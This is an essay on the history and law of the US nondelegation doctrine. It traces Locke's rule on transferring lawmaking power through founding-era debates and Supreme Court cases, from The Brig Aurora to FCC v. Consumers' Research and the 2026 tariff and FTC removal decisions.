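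An expiry date does the most to keep a transfer of power a loan. Under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, the President can impose an import surcharge for up to 150 days, after which it lapses unless Congress extends it. He can't use his veto to prolong the surcharge, because Congress can end it by doing nothing. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress has to pass a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the President who declared the emergency can veto it. Congress has kept a legal right to take the power back under both statutes, but under the second the President can usually stop it from doing so.

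A court can also change the terms of a loan after Congress has made it. Congress used to write "legislative vetoes" into statutes, provisions that let one or both houses cancel an executive decision by simple majority. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held these vetoes unconstitutional but left the delegation in that case standing. The executive kept the power, and Congress lost its easiest way of stopping a particular use of it. Congress can still refuse to fund what the executive wants to do, since a President cannot get more money by vetoing a bill. But Diedrich points out that this works poorly against tariffs and fees, which bring in money themselves.

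Diedrich finds no retrieval problem of this kind when Congress delegates to courts, states or private parties, because none of them can veto the bill that takes the power back. That is correct about votes, but a legislature can also become too dependent on a delegate to take the power back. If the steward's bailiff, who collects the rents in a distant village, keeps the only rent book and nobody else remembers which tenants owe what, the steward has the right to dismiss him but would lose track of the rents if he did. An assembly could come to depend in the same way on a company that has records and skills the assembly has lost, or on an AI system that it cannot shut down or replace.

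A practical test of whether lawmaking power has only been lent would be whether an ordinary majority of lawmakers could block the next rule made by whoever holds the power, against that holder's wishes, and make a workable rule of their own. The 150-day surcharge passes if the lawmakers can wait for it to lapse. A broad grant to a President who vetoes every attempt at repeal fails while he is in office, though the next election may change that. The assembly that depends on its contractor may fail even without a veto, and no election will help until someone rebuilds the knowledge it has lost.

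Mortenson and Bagley would probably reply that Congress keeps its full legal authority, and that a supermajority or a new President is a sufficient remedy. But they defend delegation only while its exercise remains "subject to congressional oversight and control". If a majority of both houses opposes a rule but cannot stop it, that control is already weak, which also weakens the case for treating the power as only lent.

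## Did the American founders write Locke's rule into the Constitution?

Locke's book is not law in the United States, so an American judge needs a reason to apply it. The usual reason is originalism, the view that courts should read the Constitution as people understood it when they adopted it in 1788. An originalist who relies on section 141 has to show that Americans of the time knew the passage, agreed with it, and made it part of the Constitution. These claims are easy to confuse, but people can agree with a principle without making it law. Many of the founders believed that liberty depended on annual elections, yet they adopted a Constitution that gives representatives two-year terms and senators six-year terms.

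The Constitution's text doesn't settle the question. Article I vests "All legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress, but it has no clause on whether Congress may let anyone else use them. Both sides therefore argue from what Americans wrote and did in the decades around 1788.

### Who had read section 141

The clearest borrowing from Locke, and one of the earliest, is in *The Rights of the British Colonies Asserted and Proved*, a 1764 pamphlet by the Massachusetts lawyer James Otis against Parliament's taxes on the colonies. Otis copied the opening of section 141 almost word for word, and he ended his own list of limits on lawmakers with "Their whole power is not transferable". So at least one leading colonist knew the passage and agreed with it, but how he understood it is less clear. Mortenson and Bagley, who think Locke banned only permanent transfers of lawmaking power, could point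 to the word "whole". But Otis was writing about Parliament's power over the colonists, and he didn't need to decide whether an official could make rules under a statute.

Thomas Jefferson came close to Locke's wording in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, which he published in the 1780s. Twice during the Revolutionary War, members of Virginia's House of Delegates had proposed a dictator with "every power legislative, executive and judiciary", and by Jefferson's account the second attempt failed by only a few votes. He argued that the laws of nature forbade legislators to transfer their powers "into other hands and other forms" without first asking the people. He did not name Locke there, but Locke had written of laws made "by such Men, and in such Forms" and of power placed "in other hands".

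Mortenson and Bagley treat Jefferson's objection to a dictator as another objection to permanent surrender of power. That is doubtful, because a dictator on the Roman model was supposed to be temporary, and Jefferson complained that Rome's temporary tyrants had become perpetual. He seems to have opposed granting so much power even temporarily. Still, power of life and death over everybody is far greater than a minister's power to set the duty on wine.

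After Otis, direct citations are scarce. In a supplement to *A Critical Assessment of the Originalist Case Against Administrative Regulatory Power* (2021), the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo reported that the secondary literature identifies only one American who cited the relevant part of Locke between 1765 and 1788, an anonymous newspaper essayist who objected to a plan to give the Continental Congress sweeping new powers. Mortenson and Bagley add that in the first ten years of recorded debates in Congress, Locke's name seems to have come up once, in 1792, in connection with the rules of evidence.

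Such counts miss people who used Locke without naming him, as Jefferson did. Both sides quote the historian Jack Rakove, who had no doubt that politically educated Americans knew the work of Locke, Hobbes, Montesquieu, Hume and Blackstone. But there is little evidence that they had Locke's paragraph on transferring lawmaking power in mind.

### Delegation before the Constitution

The founders might have shared Locke's view without getting it from him. Shortly before and during the Revolution, two politicians raised objections that sound like section 141, and both lost.

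In October 1764, the Pennsylvania Assembly debated petitions that the previous Assembly had sent to London, asking the king to change the colony's government. Isaac Norris, the Speaker, wanted to stop the colony's agent from presenting them without fresh orders. He argued that the House had "no Right to delegate their Powers to any Man" to alter the government. He lost by 20 votes to 12 and resigned. Mortenson and Bagley count this as a failed objection to delegation, but they allow that Norris may have been making Locke's point about who can change a government. The vote is weak evidence either way, because members who wanted the king to take over had reason to vote against Norris whatever they thought of his argument.

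The Articles of Confederation, the agreement that united the states before the Constitution, gave the national government some of the states' powers over money. Thomas Burke, a delegate to the Continental Congress, attacked this plan in 1777. He wrote that if a legislature could delegate its power to tax to anyone, it could delegate it to the executive and "may make him absolute". The states adopted the Articles anyway.

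Benjamin Franklin had taken a more relaxed view in 1755, in an imaginary dialogue defending a militia bill. One speaker asks whether a legislature may delegate its power to make laws. The other replies, "I believe not, generally; but certainly in particular Cases it may", and mentions the by-laws of corporations and the king's power to make articles of war for the army. This speaker accepts something like Locke's rule, but with exceptions broad enough to allow the militia bill.

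American legislatures did much as Franklin's speaker recommended. The Continental Congress let its Postmaster General add postal routes where he judged them necessary. In the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, it let a governor and three judges choose the civil and criminal laws of a huge territory until the settlers had an assembly, though Congress could disapprove their choices. Massachusetts let towns decide where butchers and distillers could work, and New York let its governor quarantine ships on whatever terms he thought proper. Both states' constitutions gave legislative and executive power to different bodies, and Mortenson and Bagley argue that if this separation alone had ruled out delegation, someone in those states would have noticed the conflict.

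They also point out that the founders could write a limit on delegation when they wanted one. The Articles barred Congress from delegating any decision that required the votes of nine states, such as borrowing money, to the committee that sat during its recess. The Constitution has no similar clause.

Wurman, who defends a nondelegation doctrine on originalist grounds, thinks most of this is irrelevant, because the Continental Congress and the states were delegating to subordinate governments and Britain's Parliament had no written constitution above it. James Wilson's speech to Pennsylvania's ratifying convention in November 1787 gives this view some support. Wilson recalled that Parliament passed a statute in 1539 giving Henry VIII's proclamations the force of law. He thought the statute betrayed the people, but said that strictly nobody could call it unconstitutional.

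Mortenson and Bagley cite this as a concession that legislative power could lawfully be transferred. But Wilson was arguing that the British constitution was whatever Parliament pleased, and he went on to praise the American states for putting a constitution above the legislature. That suggests he thought an American legislature could not transfer as much power as Henry's Parliament did. He did not indicate whether it could transfer less.

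### The first Congress

In 1789 James Madison proposed an amendment under which no branch of government could "exercise the powers vested in" another. Roger Sherman thought it unnecessary because the Constitution already assigned each branch its business. Madison largely agreed but thought people would like to have the rule in writing. The House passed the amendment, but the Senate dropped it.

Wurman calls this "the nondelegation amendment" and takes the exchange as a sign that both men thought the rule was already in the Constitution. Mortenson and Bagley reply that the amendment would have stopped one branch from seizing another's power, and that a President does not do this by making rules under a statute. The amendment's wording fits either reading. Nobody in the recorded exchange mentioned a statute that gave power away, so the exchange is poor evidence for a rule about such statutes.

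The same Congress passed several broad delegations. Wurman and Hamburger, another originalist critic of delegation, have explanations for each of them, and Mortenson and Bagley have replies.

| Statute | What Congress left to others | Why critics of delegation discount it | Mortenson and Bagley's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest Ordinance, readopted in 1789 | A governor and three judges chose the territory's civil and criminal laws | Wurman: territorial governments do not exercise the powers "of the United States". Hamburger: Congress was recognising local self-government | No one at the time drew either distinction |
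| Patent Act, 1790 | Three officials could grant a patent if they thought an invention "sufficiently useful or important" | Hamburger: a patent is a privilege and not a binding rule | A patent forbids everybody else to copy the invention |
| Indian trade law, 1790 | Licensed traders had to obey whatever rules the President prescribed | Hamburger: the law dealt with conduct across borders | Washington's rules applied within the United States, including to trade with tribes inside state borders |

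The appeal to local self-government is weak for the Northwest Territory, since the settlers elected neither the governor nor the judges. It is more plausible that Congress felt freer with land it owned than with citizens of the states. But Mortenson and Bagley object more generally that such explanations resemble overfitting in statistics, where a model with enough special exceptions will fit any set of data and explain none of it. They want evidence that people in 1790 thought these distinctions mattered to delegation, and they report finding none.

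### Post roads and armies

The House first argued about delegation at length in 1791. The Constitution gives Congress the power to establish "Post Offices and post Roads", and a committee's bill listed the roads town by town from Maine to Georgia. Theodore Sedgwick moved to replace the list with whatever route the President chose. John Page answered that if the House could leave this to the President, it could leave him everything else and might as well adjourn. Madison saw no need for "alienating the powers of the House" and said that doing so would violate the Constitution. The House rejected the motion.

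Wurman counts seven members who objected on constitutional grounds, although the reporter didn't record the constitutional arguments of two of them. Mortenson and Bagley count "probably only two", Page and Madison. The counts differ because remarks like Thomas Hartley's, that Congress "ought not to delegate the power to any other person", could be about law or about good policy. Members also had a selfish reason to keep the decision, because a post road was worth a good deal to the towns on it.

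Wurman's stronger point is that Sedgwick himself denied wanting to give the President all the House's business. Sedgwick said the House should establish the principle and leave the details to the executive. So he seems to have accepted a limit and argued that his proposal was within it. Only one supporter, Benjamin Bourne, came close to denying any limit. He said Congress could establish the roads "by themselves or by any other person, which amounts to the same thing".

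However, the debate is less useful to modern originalists than it looks. Many of them want a doctrine that protects private people from rules made by officials, and a post road doesn't order anyone to do anything. The objectors of 1791 would also have forbidden a delegation that most versions of the modern doctrine allow. And the act that Congress finally passed let the Postmaster General add roads by contract for up to eight years and decide where to put the post offices, even though the Constitution mentions offices and roads together. Wurman reasonably treats these choices as details once Congress had fixed the main routes, but that reading allows officials a good deal of discretion.

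In 1798, when war with France seemed likely, the House debated a bill to let the President decide whether to raise an army of up to 10,000 men. Albert Gallatin asked why Congress could not also delegate the power to tax if it could delegate this one. This time the bill's supporters attacked the argument itself. Samuel Dana called it "perfectly ridiculous" and said it would turn members of Congress into tax-gatherers and recruiting sergeants. The Speaker, Jonathan Dayton, marvelled at "the novelty of the discovery", and the bill passed.

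Wurman had stressed that no member except Bourne ever claimed Congress could delegate without limit. He treated their silence as a clue, like the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. In their 2022 reply, Mortenson and Bagley cited Dana and Dayton to show that some members did deny the doctrine almost as soon as they heard it. Dana was ridiculing an extreme version, under which Congress would have to do everything itself, and he might have accepted a milder one. But Dayton's joke would not have worked if his colleagues had all long taken the rule for granted.

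### Madison's test

Madison gave the fullest founding-era argument for a limit on delegation in his *Report of 1800*, which defended Virginia's protest against the Alien and Sedition Acts. One of these, the Alien Friends Act of 1798, let the President expel any foreigner he judged "dangerous to the peace and safety of the United States". Madison argued that a real law must contain "details, definitions, and rules", especially when it affects someone's liberty or property. If a general grant of authority were enough, he wrote, a legislature could transfer its whole power and "proclamations might become substitutes for laws".

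Madison's objection goes well beyond a ban on permanently surrendering lawmaking power, because he thought the act delegated too much even though it was due to expire after two years. He also offered something like a test, under which Congress must decide more for itself when more is at stake. His argument would be very good evidence for an originalist if it dated from 1788.

Madison was writing twelve years later, as a leader of the opposition. Two members of the House had raised similar objections in 1798, but Congress passed the act anyway. Mortenson and Bagley call Madison's argument "unusual to the point of idiosyncrasy".

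Mortenson and Bagley also doubt that Madison always believed it. According to work by Christine Chabot that they discuss, Madison moved in 1790 to let President Washington borrow money with hardly any restriction. They also cite the legal scholar Richard Primus on the dispute over where to put the national capital. In 1789 Madison argued that the Constitution forbade Congress to choose the site by statute, and in 1790 he argued that it required Congress to do so. Wurman says that Madison was consistent about delegation, but the borrowing motion makes that hard to accept.

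Madison's test may be a good reading of what the separation of powers requires, even if he adopted it because it suited him politically. But it isn't good evidence that the people who ratified the Constitution had read it that way.

### The tax boards of 1798

The federal tax on real estate of 1798 has given originalists more trouble than any other statute. Parrillo chose it because their usual explanations for early delegations don't apply to it. The tax had nothing to do with territories or foreign trade, and nobody could avoid it by declining a government benefit. It directly challenges Justice Clarence Thomas's view, described in The Regulatory Review's *An Early History of Rulemaking Power* (2021), that Congress may not let the executive issue "generally applicable rules of private conduct".

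Congress set the total to raise and divided it among the states. Within each state the tax fell first on enslaved people and houses, and a tax on land made up the rest. Local assessors valued the property. A federal board in each state could then raise or lower the valuations across a whole district by a percentage, "as shall appear to be just and equitable".

Suppose a state still had to raise $100,000 from land and had two districts, each with land worth $5 million. (The figures are invented.) Each district would pay $50,000. If the board decided that the assessors in the first district had been too lenient and raised its valuation by 50 per cent, its land would count as $7.5 million out of $12.5 million. Its owners would pay $60,000, and those in the other district $40,000. The board would have raised one group's taxes by a fifth and cut the other's by a fifth, without a vote in Congress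 or a formula to follow. Members debated the tax at length, but Mortenson and Bagley, relying on Parrillo, report that none suggested the Constitution required Congress to make the important decisions itself.

Wurman concedes that this is "the strongest evidence in favor of a weak nondelegation doctrine", but answers that Congress had already settled the controversial questions, such as how much to raise and whether to tax houses separately from land. In a response to Parrillo (announced on Legal History Blog, 2022), Ann Woolhandler approaches taxation through public rights, meaning claims that belong to the government and not to private people. On that approach, Congress might have more freedom to delegate power over taxes than over ordinary conduct. Mortenson and Bagley reply that they can't find anyone in the early debates who connected public or private rights with delegation.

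Wurman's answer is the better of the two, because a board that corrects valuations is at least partly finding facts. It could not create a new tax or exempt favored owners' houses from an existing one. But a farmer whose tax bill rose by a fifth is unlikely to have considered the increase a detail. The boards are strong evidence against the claim that officials could never make binding general decisions about private property, but weaker evidence against the claim that Congress had to settle the main policy questions first.

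### The burden of proof

The record so far contains a handful of objections to delegation, most of them unsuccessful, and many broad statutes. What this proves depends on which side has the burden of proof. Wurman thinks the founders' general statements about government supply much of the evidence. The founders repeatedly said they had designed each branch to suit its own work. Congress, for example, would bring together members who knew the trade and laws of every state. Letting one branch do another's work would defeat the purpose of this design, so Wurman thinks each such statement implied a limit on delegation.

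Mortenson and Bagley reply that a member who knows his district well may decide that delegating is best for it. They doubt that many founders had a settled view on delegation before the late 1790s, and they don't claim that the founders considered and approved unlimited delegation. In 1788 people worried about legislatures taking too much power, and Madison wrote that in a republic the legislature "necessarily predominates". Few people were thinking about a Congress that might want to give its power away.

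Mortenson and Bagley then test the originalists' argument by originalist standards. Originalist judges have long refused to infer a general right to privacy from the several clauses of the Constitution that protect particular kinds of privacy. By the same reasoning, a Constitution that separates powers in particular ways need not contain a general ban on delegation. Some newer originalists are willing to derive rules from broad principles, but they then have less reason to object when other judges do the same for privacy.

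This is a fair argument against an originalist who wants judges to enforce only what the adopters agreed on. It doesn't show that the ban is a bad idea or that non-originalist judges couldn't adopt it.

### Should Locke count at all?

Those who cite Locke on this question usually point to his influence on the framers. In his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Gorsuch quoted section 141 and described Locke as one of the thinkers who most shaped the framers' understanding of the separation of powers. As Mortenson and Bagley report, Primus pointed out that Gorsuch "cites no authority for the proposition". They add that even a judge who had read Locke correctly would need to explain why one paragraph of an English treatise should outweigh what Americans thought and did.

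Christopher Havasy, Joshua Macey and Brian Richardson make a broader version of this objection in *Against Political Theory in Constitutional Interpretation* (2023). The founders read many theorists, who disagreed about how to arrange a government, so a judge free to choose whichever one suits the case can reach almost any result. Havasy, Macey and Richardson would therefore require proof that someone used a theory in an American constitutional debate before a court treats it as a guide to the Constitution.

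Wurman partly answers this with evidence that Founding-era critics of delegation kept using Locke's vocabulary, even if they didn't name him. In 1791 Madison spoke of "alienating" the House's powers, and in the same debate John Vining denied that the power over post roads could be "transferred to the President". In 1798 John Nicholas used the same verb as Vining about the army bill. Wurman also uses these speeches against Mortenson and Bagley's reading of "transfer", because the speakers applied the word to powers that Congress could in theory take back.

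The speeches show that some Americans thought an ordinary statute could transfer too much power, but they are much weaker evidence of Locke's influence. "Transfer" was a common word for passing on property or power, and a politician who disliked a bill had good reason to describe it as a surrender, as Mortenson and Bagley observe. Jefferson's "other hands and other forms" is stronger evidence because it repeats a pair of Locke's ideas and not just a verb.

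The evidence that section 141 shaped the Constitution is modest by the standard that Havasy, Macey and Richardson set. Otis and the newspaper essayist used the section in arguments about Parliament and the Continental Congress, and Jefferson probably drew on it to argue against a dictator for Virginia. All three worried about large shifts of power between governments or to one man. Nobody has found an American of the period who cited the section against a statute that let an official make rules.

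### What the two sides now share

The dispute is narrower than its tone suggests. Mortenson and Bagley accept that some political theorists of the time might have objected to a complete and irrevocable transfer of Congress's power. They don't object to calling that limit a nondelegation doctrine, but say it would permit every delegation in force today. They also admit that a delegation even more extravagant than the ones they found might have led most of the founders to object on constitutional grounds. Parrillo assumes for the sake of argument that the founders believed in some limit, but finds no useful specifics about where it lay. Mortenson and Bagley say their position is very close to his.

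On the other side, Wurman calls the history "a bit messy" and does not think it forbids all executive rulemaking. He suspects that "some, but hardly all" of modern administrative government is unconstitutional. Gordon (2020) is more confident, arguing in *Nondelegation Misinformation* that an originalist reading amply justifies the doctrine.

The doctrine's defenders still disagree about what it forbids. Hamburger objects to any binding national rule on domestic matters unless Congress enacted it. Michael Rappaport would ban delegated rules about private rights but allow discretion over spending and foreign affairs, while Wurman would have Congress decide whatever is important. Their disagreement makes it harder to argue that the founders all understood a rule so well that nobody needed to write it down, though it doesn't prove that they had no rule.

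The evidence best supports a version of Locke's rule that few people would now dispute, under which Congress may not give up lawmaking altogether. From 1791 onwards some members of Congress believed in a stricter limit, and Madison eventually made a respectable argument for it. But the ratifiers of 1788 left too little evidence to show that they believed in a stricter limit too, or where they would have drawn it.

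## How far do American courts let Congress delegate?

Judges have had to work out most of the rule themselves because they have so little guidance from 1788. The Supreme Court has stated the rule many times, but the *Harvard Law Review* comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* counts only two cases in which the Court struck down a statute for breaking it, both in 1935. In nearly all the others, the Court found some reason why Congress had not really handed over the power to make laws, and those reasons make up most of the doctrine.

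### Finding facts and filling in details

In 1810 Congress provided that if Britain or France stopped interfering with neutral shipping and the President proclaimed it, an expired ban on trade would revive against the other country unless it stopped too. President Madison proclaimed that France had stopped, and officials seized a cargo that arrived from Liverpool. Its owner's lawyer argued that Congress "could not transfer the legislative power to the President". In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court answered that Congress could revive a law on a condition just as it could revive one outright. Congress had decided what would follow in each case, and Madison only had to say which case had arisen.

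*Wayman v. Southard* (1825) involved more discretion. Congress had let the federal courts alter the rules for carrying out their judgments, such as those for seizing and selling a debtor's goods. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Congress could not delegate powers that were "strictly and exclusively legislative". But on matters "of less interest", it could make a general provision and let others "fill up the details". He admitted that the boundary between important matters and details was hard to find, and he gave no method for finding it.

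Neither opinion mentioned Locke. His rule reached American courts partly through Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge whose *Treatise on the Constitutional Limitations* (1868) became a standard work on what legislatures may do. Cooley cited Locke and wrote that one of the "settled maxims" of constitutional law is that a legislature cannot delegate the power to make laws. He argued that this power "must remain" where the people placed it, because they entrusted it to the legislature's judgement and the legislature may not substitute anyone else's. State judges repeated Cooley's version for decades, often in disputes over laws that took effect only if local voters approved them.

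The Supreme Court stated the rule just as firmly in *Field v. Clark* (1892), and then upheld the statute. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods free of duty. It told the President to suspend this for any country whose own duties on American products he thought "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The Court said everyone recognised that Congress cannot delegate legislative power to the President, but held that he had merely found a fact, as Madison had. That is hard to accept, because deciding whether a duty is unreasonable takes more judgement than noticing whether France has stopped seizing ships. Two justices disagreed with the majority on this point. (The opinion does quote a case called *Locke's Appeal*, but that Locke was a litigant in a Pennsylvania dispute over liquor licences.)

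According to Eskridge and Rao's *Article I, Section 1*, the Supreme Court struck down no laws for improper delegation in the nineteenth century.

### An intelligible principle

The modern test comes from another tariff case, *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). A 1922 act let the President adjust a duty if it did not make up the difference between the cost of making a product at home and abroad. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical, from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. Chief Justice William Howard Taft upheld the act for a unanimous Court. He wrote that Congress does not delegate legislative power if it lays down an "intelligible principle" that the person given the power must follow.

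Coolidge had very little freedom. He had to investigate production costs first, and the act did not let him change a duty by more than half, so he could charge at most six cents. Justice Neil Gorsuch argues in his dissent in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that Taft was only summarising the older rules about facts and details, and that later judges have read the phrase much more loosely.

Both statutes that the Court struck down in 1935 were parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, Congress's attempt to lift the country out of the Depression. One section let the President ban the interstate shipment of oil produced in excess of state quotas. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court objected that Congress had declared no policy on whether or when he should impose the ban. *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned a much larger power. The President could approve "codes of fair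 competition" for any trade, usually drafted by its own trade associations, and breaking a code was a crime. The Schechters, who sold poultry in Brooklyn, had broken one. The Court unanimously held that the act gave the President "virtually unfettered" power over the nation's industries, because it offered little guidance beyond a general hope of economic recovery.

### One statute that passes and one that fails

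Suppose Congress enacts this statute: "The Secretary of Commerce shall charge importers of wine a duty sufficient to pay for testing imported wine for substances dangerous to health." Under the test as Justice Elena Kagan applied it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a court looks for the "general policy" that the official must pursue and the "boundaries" of his authority. Here the policy is to pay for safety tests, and the boundaries are that the Secretary may charge only wine importers, and only as much as the tests cost.

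A court must also be able to tell whether the official has obeyed. If the tests cost $20 million a year and the country imports $1 billion worth of wine, a duty of 2 per cent will pay for them. A Secretary who charged 10 per cent would raise $100 million, and an importer could prove that he had broken the statute. The delegation is therefore allowed, even though Congress never chose a rate.

The second statute reads, "The President may make rules for the wine trade, and anyone who breaks them commits a crime." It names a subject but no aim, so if the President closed half the country's vineyards, their owners could not argue that he had gone beyond the statute, because it sets no standard for judging his order. A court would very probably strike it down, as the Supreme Court did with the statute in *Schechter*.

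Adding the words "in the public interest" might or might not save it. The Court has accepted those words in a law on broadcasting licences because the rest of the law showed which interests Congress meant. Congress must also give more guidance when the power it delegates is larger. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court suggested that Congress need hardly guide an agency that defines "country elevators", which are stores for grain, but must give it substantial guidance on rules that affect the whole economy. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, all the main opinions in *Consumers' Research* emphasised two principles, attention to context and attention to the size of the power. Neither principle gives a clear cut-off, so lawyers mostly argue by comparing a new statute with those the Court has already approved.

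### Sentencing guidelines and clean air

Courts usually uphold Congress's delegations. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), eight justices let Congress delegate to the Sentencing Commission the power to write guidelines that federal judges had to follow in sentencing. They reasoned that Congress had told the commission which purposes to serve and which factors to consider, and added that in "our increasingly complex society" Congress could not do its job without delegating.

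Justice Antonin Scalia dissented on grounds closer to Locke than the majority's test. He conceded that officials always need some discretion, so the usual dispute was "a question of degree", and he doubted that judges could measure the degree better than Congress. But he thought officials could make rules only as part of executing laws or deciding cases. The commission did neither and existed only to write rules, so he called it a "junior-varsity Congress". Under Locke's distinction between making laws and making legislators, a body that only makes binding rules seems closer to being a legislator than a minister who sets a duty while running the customs service.

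Twelve years later, Scalia wrote the Court's opinion in *Whitman*, which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set air quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health". He read "requisite" to mean neither higher nor lower than necessary. The lower court had thought the statute too vague but had invited the agency to save it by adopting a narrower interpretation. Scalia rejected that remedy because, if Congress had given the agency too much power, choosing to use only some of it would itself be an exercise of the forbidden power. Locke's argument from the grant leads to the same conclusion.

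Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but wanted the Court to admit that the agency was exercising legislative power and that Congress could delegate it within limits. The majority kept the older explanation that Congress had delegated no legislative power.

### Four votes for a stricter test

In 1980 Justice William Rehnquist quoted section 141 in an opinion that would have struck down the part of a workplace safety law that required the government to limit toxic substances as far as "feasible". No other justice joined him. Gorsuch revived the argument with more support in *Gundy v. United States* (2019).

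In 2006 Congress passed a law that required sex offenders to register with the authorities. It let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of the requirement to the roughly half a million people convicted before it passed. Herman Gundy, one of those people, challenged his conviction for failing to register and lost by five votes to three. Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law as requiring the Attorney General to register all the earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left him little to decide except the timing. She warned that if this delegation was unconstitutional, "then most of Government is unconstitutional".

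Gorsuch, with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, read the same words as letting the country's chief prosecutor "write his own criminal code". He would have returned to the nineteenth-century categories. Under his test, Congress must make the policy decisions itself when it regulates private conduct. It may let officials fill in the details, or make a rule depend on facts that they find. It may also give the executive wide discretion over matters already partly within the executive's own authority, such as foreign affairs. In his view, the Gundy law failed this test because it let an official decide whether half a million people had to register at all.

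The consequences Kagan warned about depend on how generously judges would read "details". If the method of collecting a debt is a detail, as in *Wayman*, a safe level of lead in drinking water might be one too, or it might be the whole policy. Gorsuch's test therefore leaves judges with much the same question of degree that troubled Scalia, but it would require them to rule against Congress more often.

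Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote against Gundy without accepting Kagan's reasoning. As Reason magazine reported, he said he would support an effort to reconsider the doctrine, but thought it would be "freakish" to single out this law while most of the Court was unwilling to do so. Justice Brett Kavanaugh did not take part in the case, but later that year he wrote, in a statement on another sex offender's appeal, that Gorsuch's analysis "may warrant further consideration". That made five justices who were at least interested in reconsidering the doctrine. The legal scholar Sohoni concluded at the time that *Gundy* mattered less for what the Court had done than for what the separate opinions suggested it would do next.

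### A charge on the phone bill

In *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, on 27 June 2025, the Court voted six to three to keep the intelligible principle test, despite expectations of a change. Roberts and Kavanaugh were both in the majority.

The case was about a charge that appears on most American phone bills. Congress requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate each quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue from interstate and international calls. If the fund needs a quarter of that revenue, a company that expects $100 million from such calls pays $25 million, and it may pass the cost on to its customers. The statute sets no maximum rate and requires only that the payments be "sufficient" to support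 the programmes.

Kagan held that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum. If you ask a friend to order enough food for five people and he orders 500 pizzas, she wrote, he has not followed your instructions. She also found that the fund may support only services that are essential, affordable and already used by most households. Gorsuch replied that the statute requires the FCC only to "consider" those criteria, and that the agency had long denied that a service must meet all of them. He accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it.

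They also disagreed about whether the limits had worked. Gorsuch compared 1998 with 2024 and found that spending had nearly doubled after adjusting for inflation. Kagan started from 1999, when all the programmes were running, and found a much smaller rise, from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Her baseline is fairer for judging whether the agency has enlarged a working programme. But the rate itself rose from under 4 per cent in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent, partly because companies now earn less from long-distance calls, and Congress never voted on any of the increases.

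Gorsuch argued that the statute failed even the existing test, and did not ask the Court to adopt the one he had proposed in *Gundy*. He reasoned that taxation is among the greatest powers of government and that Congress had always set either a rate or, for some property taxes, a total. The 1798 property tax let boards raise a whole district's valuations, but Congress fixed the total at $2 million. He treated charges that cover a cost the payer creates as fees, which need less guidance, so he might well accept the wine-testing duty. Kagan answered that the Court had already refused, in 1928 and again in 1989, to make a special rule for taxes.

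The FCC gets its forecasts from a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, and the challengers said this was a second unlawful delegation. American courts are stricter about giving government power to private bodies, and in 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their rivals. But the majority relied on a 1940 case in which coal companies only proposed prices, which an agency could approve, reject or change. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures, and the company may not make policy. The challengers complained that the FCC approved the figures almost automatically. Kagan replied that the legal test is whether the figures need the agency's approval to take effect, "regardless of how freely given".

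Under this test, an agency that no longer understood its contractor's figures could still pass by signing them. Kagan did suggest more innocent reasons why the FCC rarely changed anything, such as informal discussion before the company submitted its forecasts. The company was also mostly adding up numbers under detailed rules. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion but doubted that there should be a separate doctrine against private delegation, because she found no basis for it in the Constitution's text.

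### Major questions and the President's tariffs

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh gave two reasons for keeping the old test: nobody had agreed on a workable replacement, and the Court had recently found other ways to control agencies. In 2024 it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. It had also developed the major questions doctrine, under which judges presume that Congress has not given the executive power to decide a matter of great economic and political significance unless a statute clearly grants it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), for example, the Court refused to read an old provision of the Clean Air Act as letting the EPA push power generation away from coal.

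The tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, tested the major questions doctrine against a President's own decision. The emergency-powers statute lets the President "regulate … importation", and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that these words did not cover tariffs. The justices split into three camps, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), and only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine. The others in the majority reached the same result without it. Del Terzo's *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026) therefore describes the doctrine's future as "far from settled". Kavanaugh had argued in *Consumers' Research* that the doctrine should not apply to foreign policy or national security, where he thinks Congress usually means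 to give the President broad discretion.

The ruling took a large power away from the President, but it did not limit what Congress may give him. A new law that clearly authorised tariffs and included some guidance would probably satisfy *Hampton*. In his *Consumers' Research* dissent, Gorsuch conceded that no rule of interpretation can stop Congress from giving up its power when it does so "clearly and unmistakably".

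### When independent agencies answer to the President

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) changed who controls much of the power that Congress has delegated. On 29 June, six justices held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. They overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such officials from dismissal without cause. The FTC can make rules against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and its statute lets it decide which practices those are.

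Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but wrote a solo concurrence about its effects. He argued that Congress had given the independent agencies broad power to make rules, perhaps because it expected them to be independent. The three dissenters agreed that independence had mattered to Congress. Gorsuch wrote that "the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand" now, including for rules that create new regulatory crimes. A President could also combine powers that Congress had meant to keep apart. For example, a company that survived an investigation by one agency might then face a hostile rule from another.

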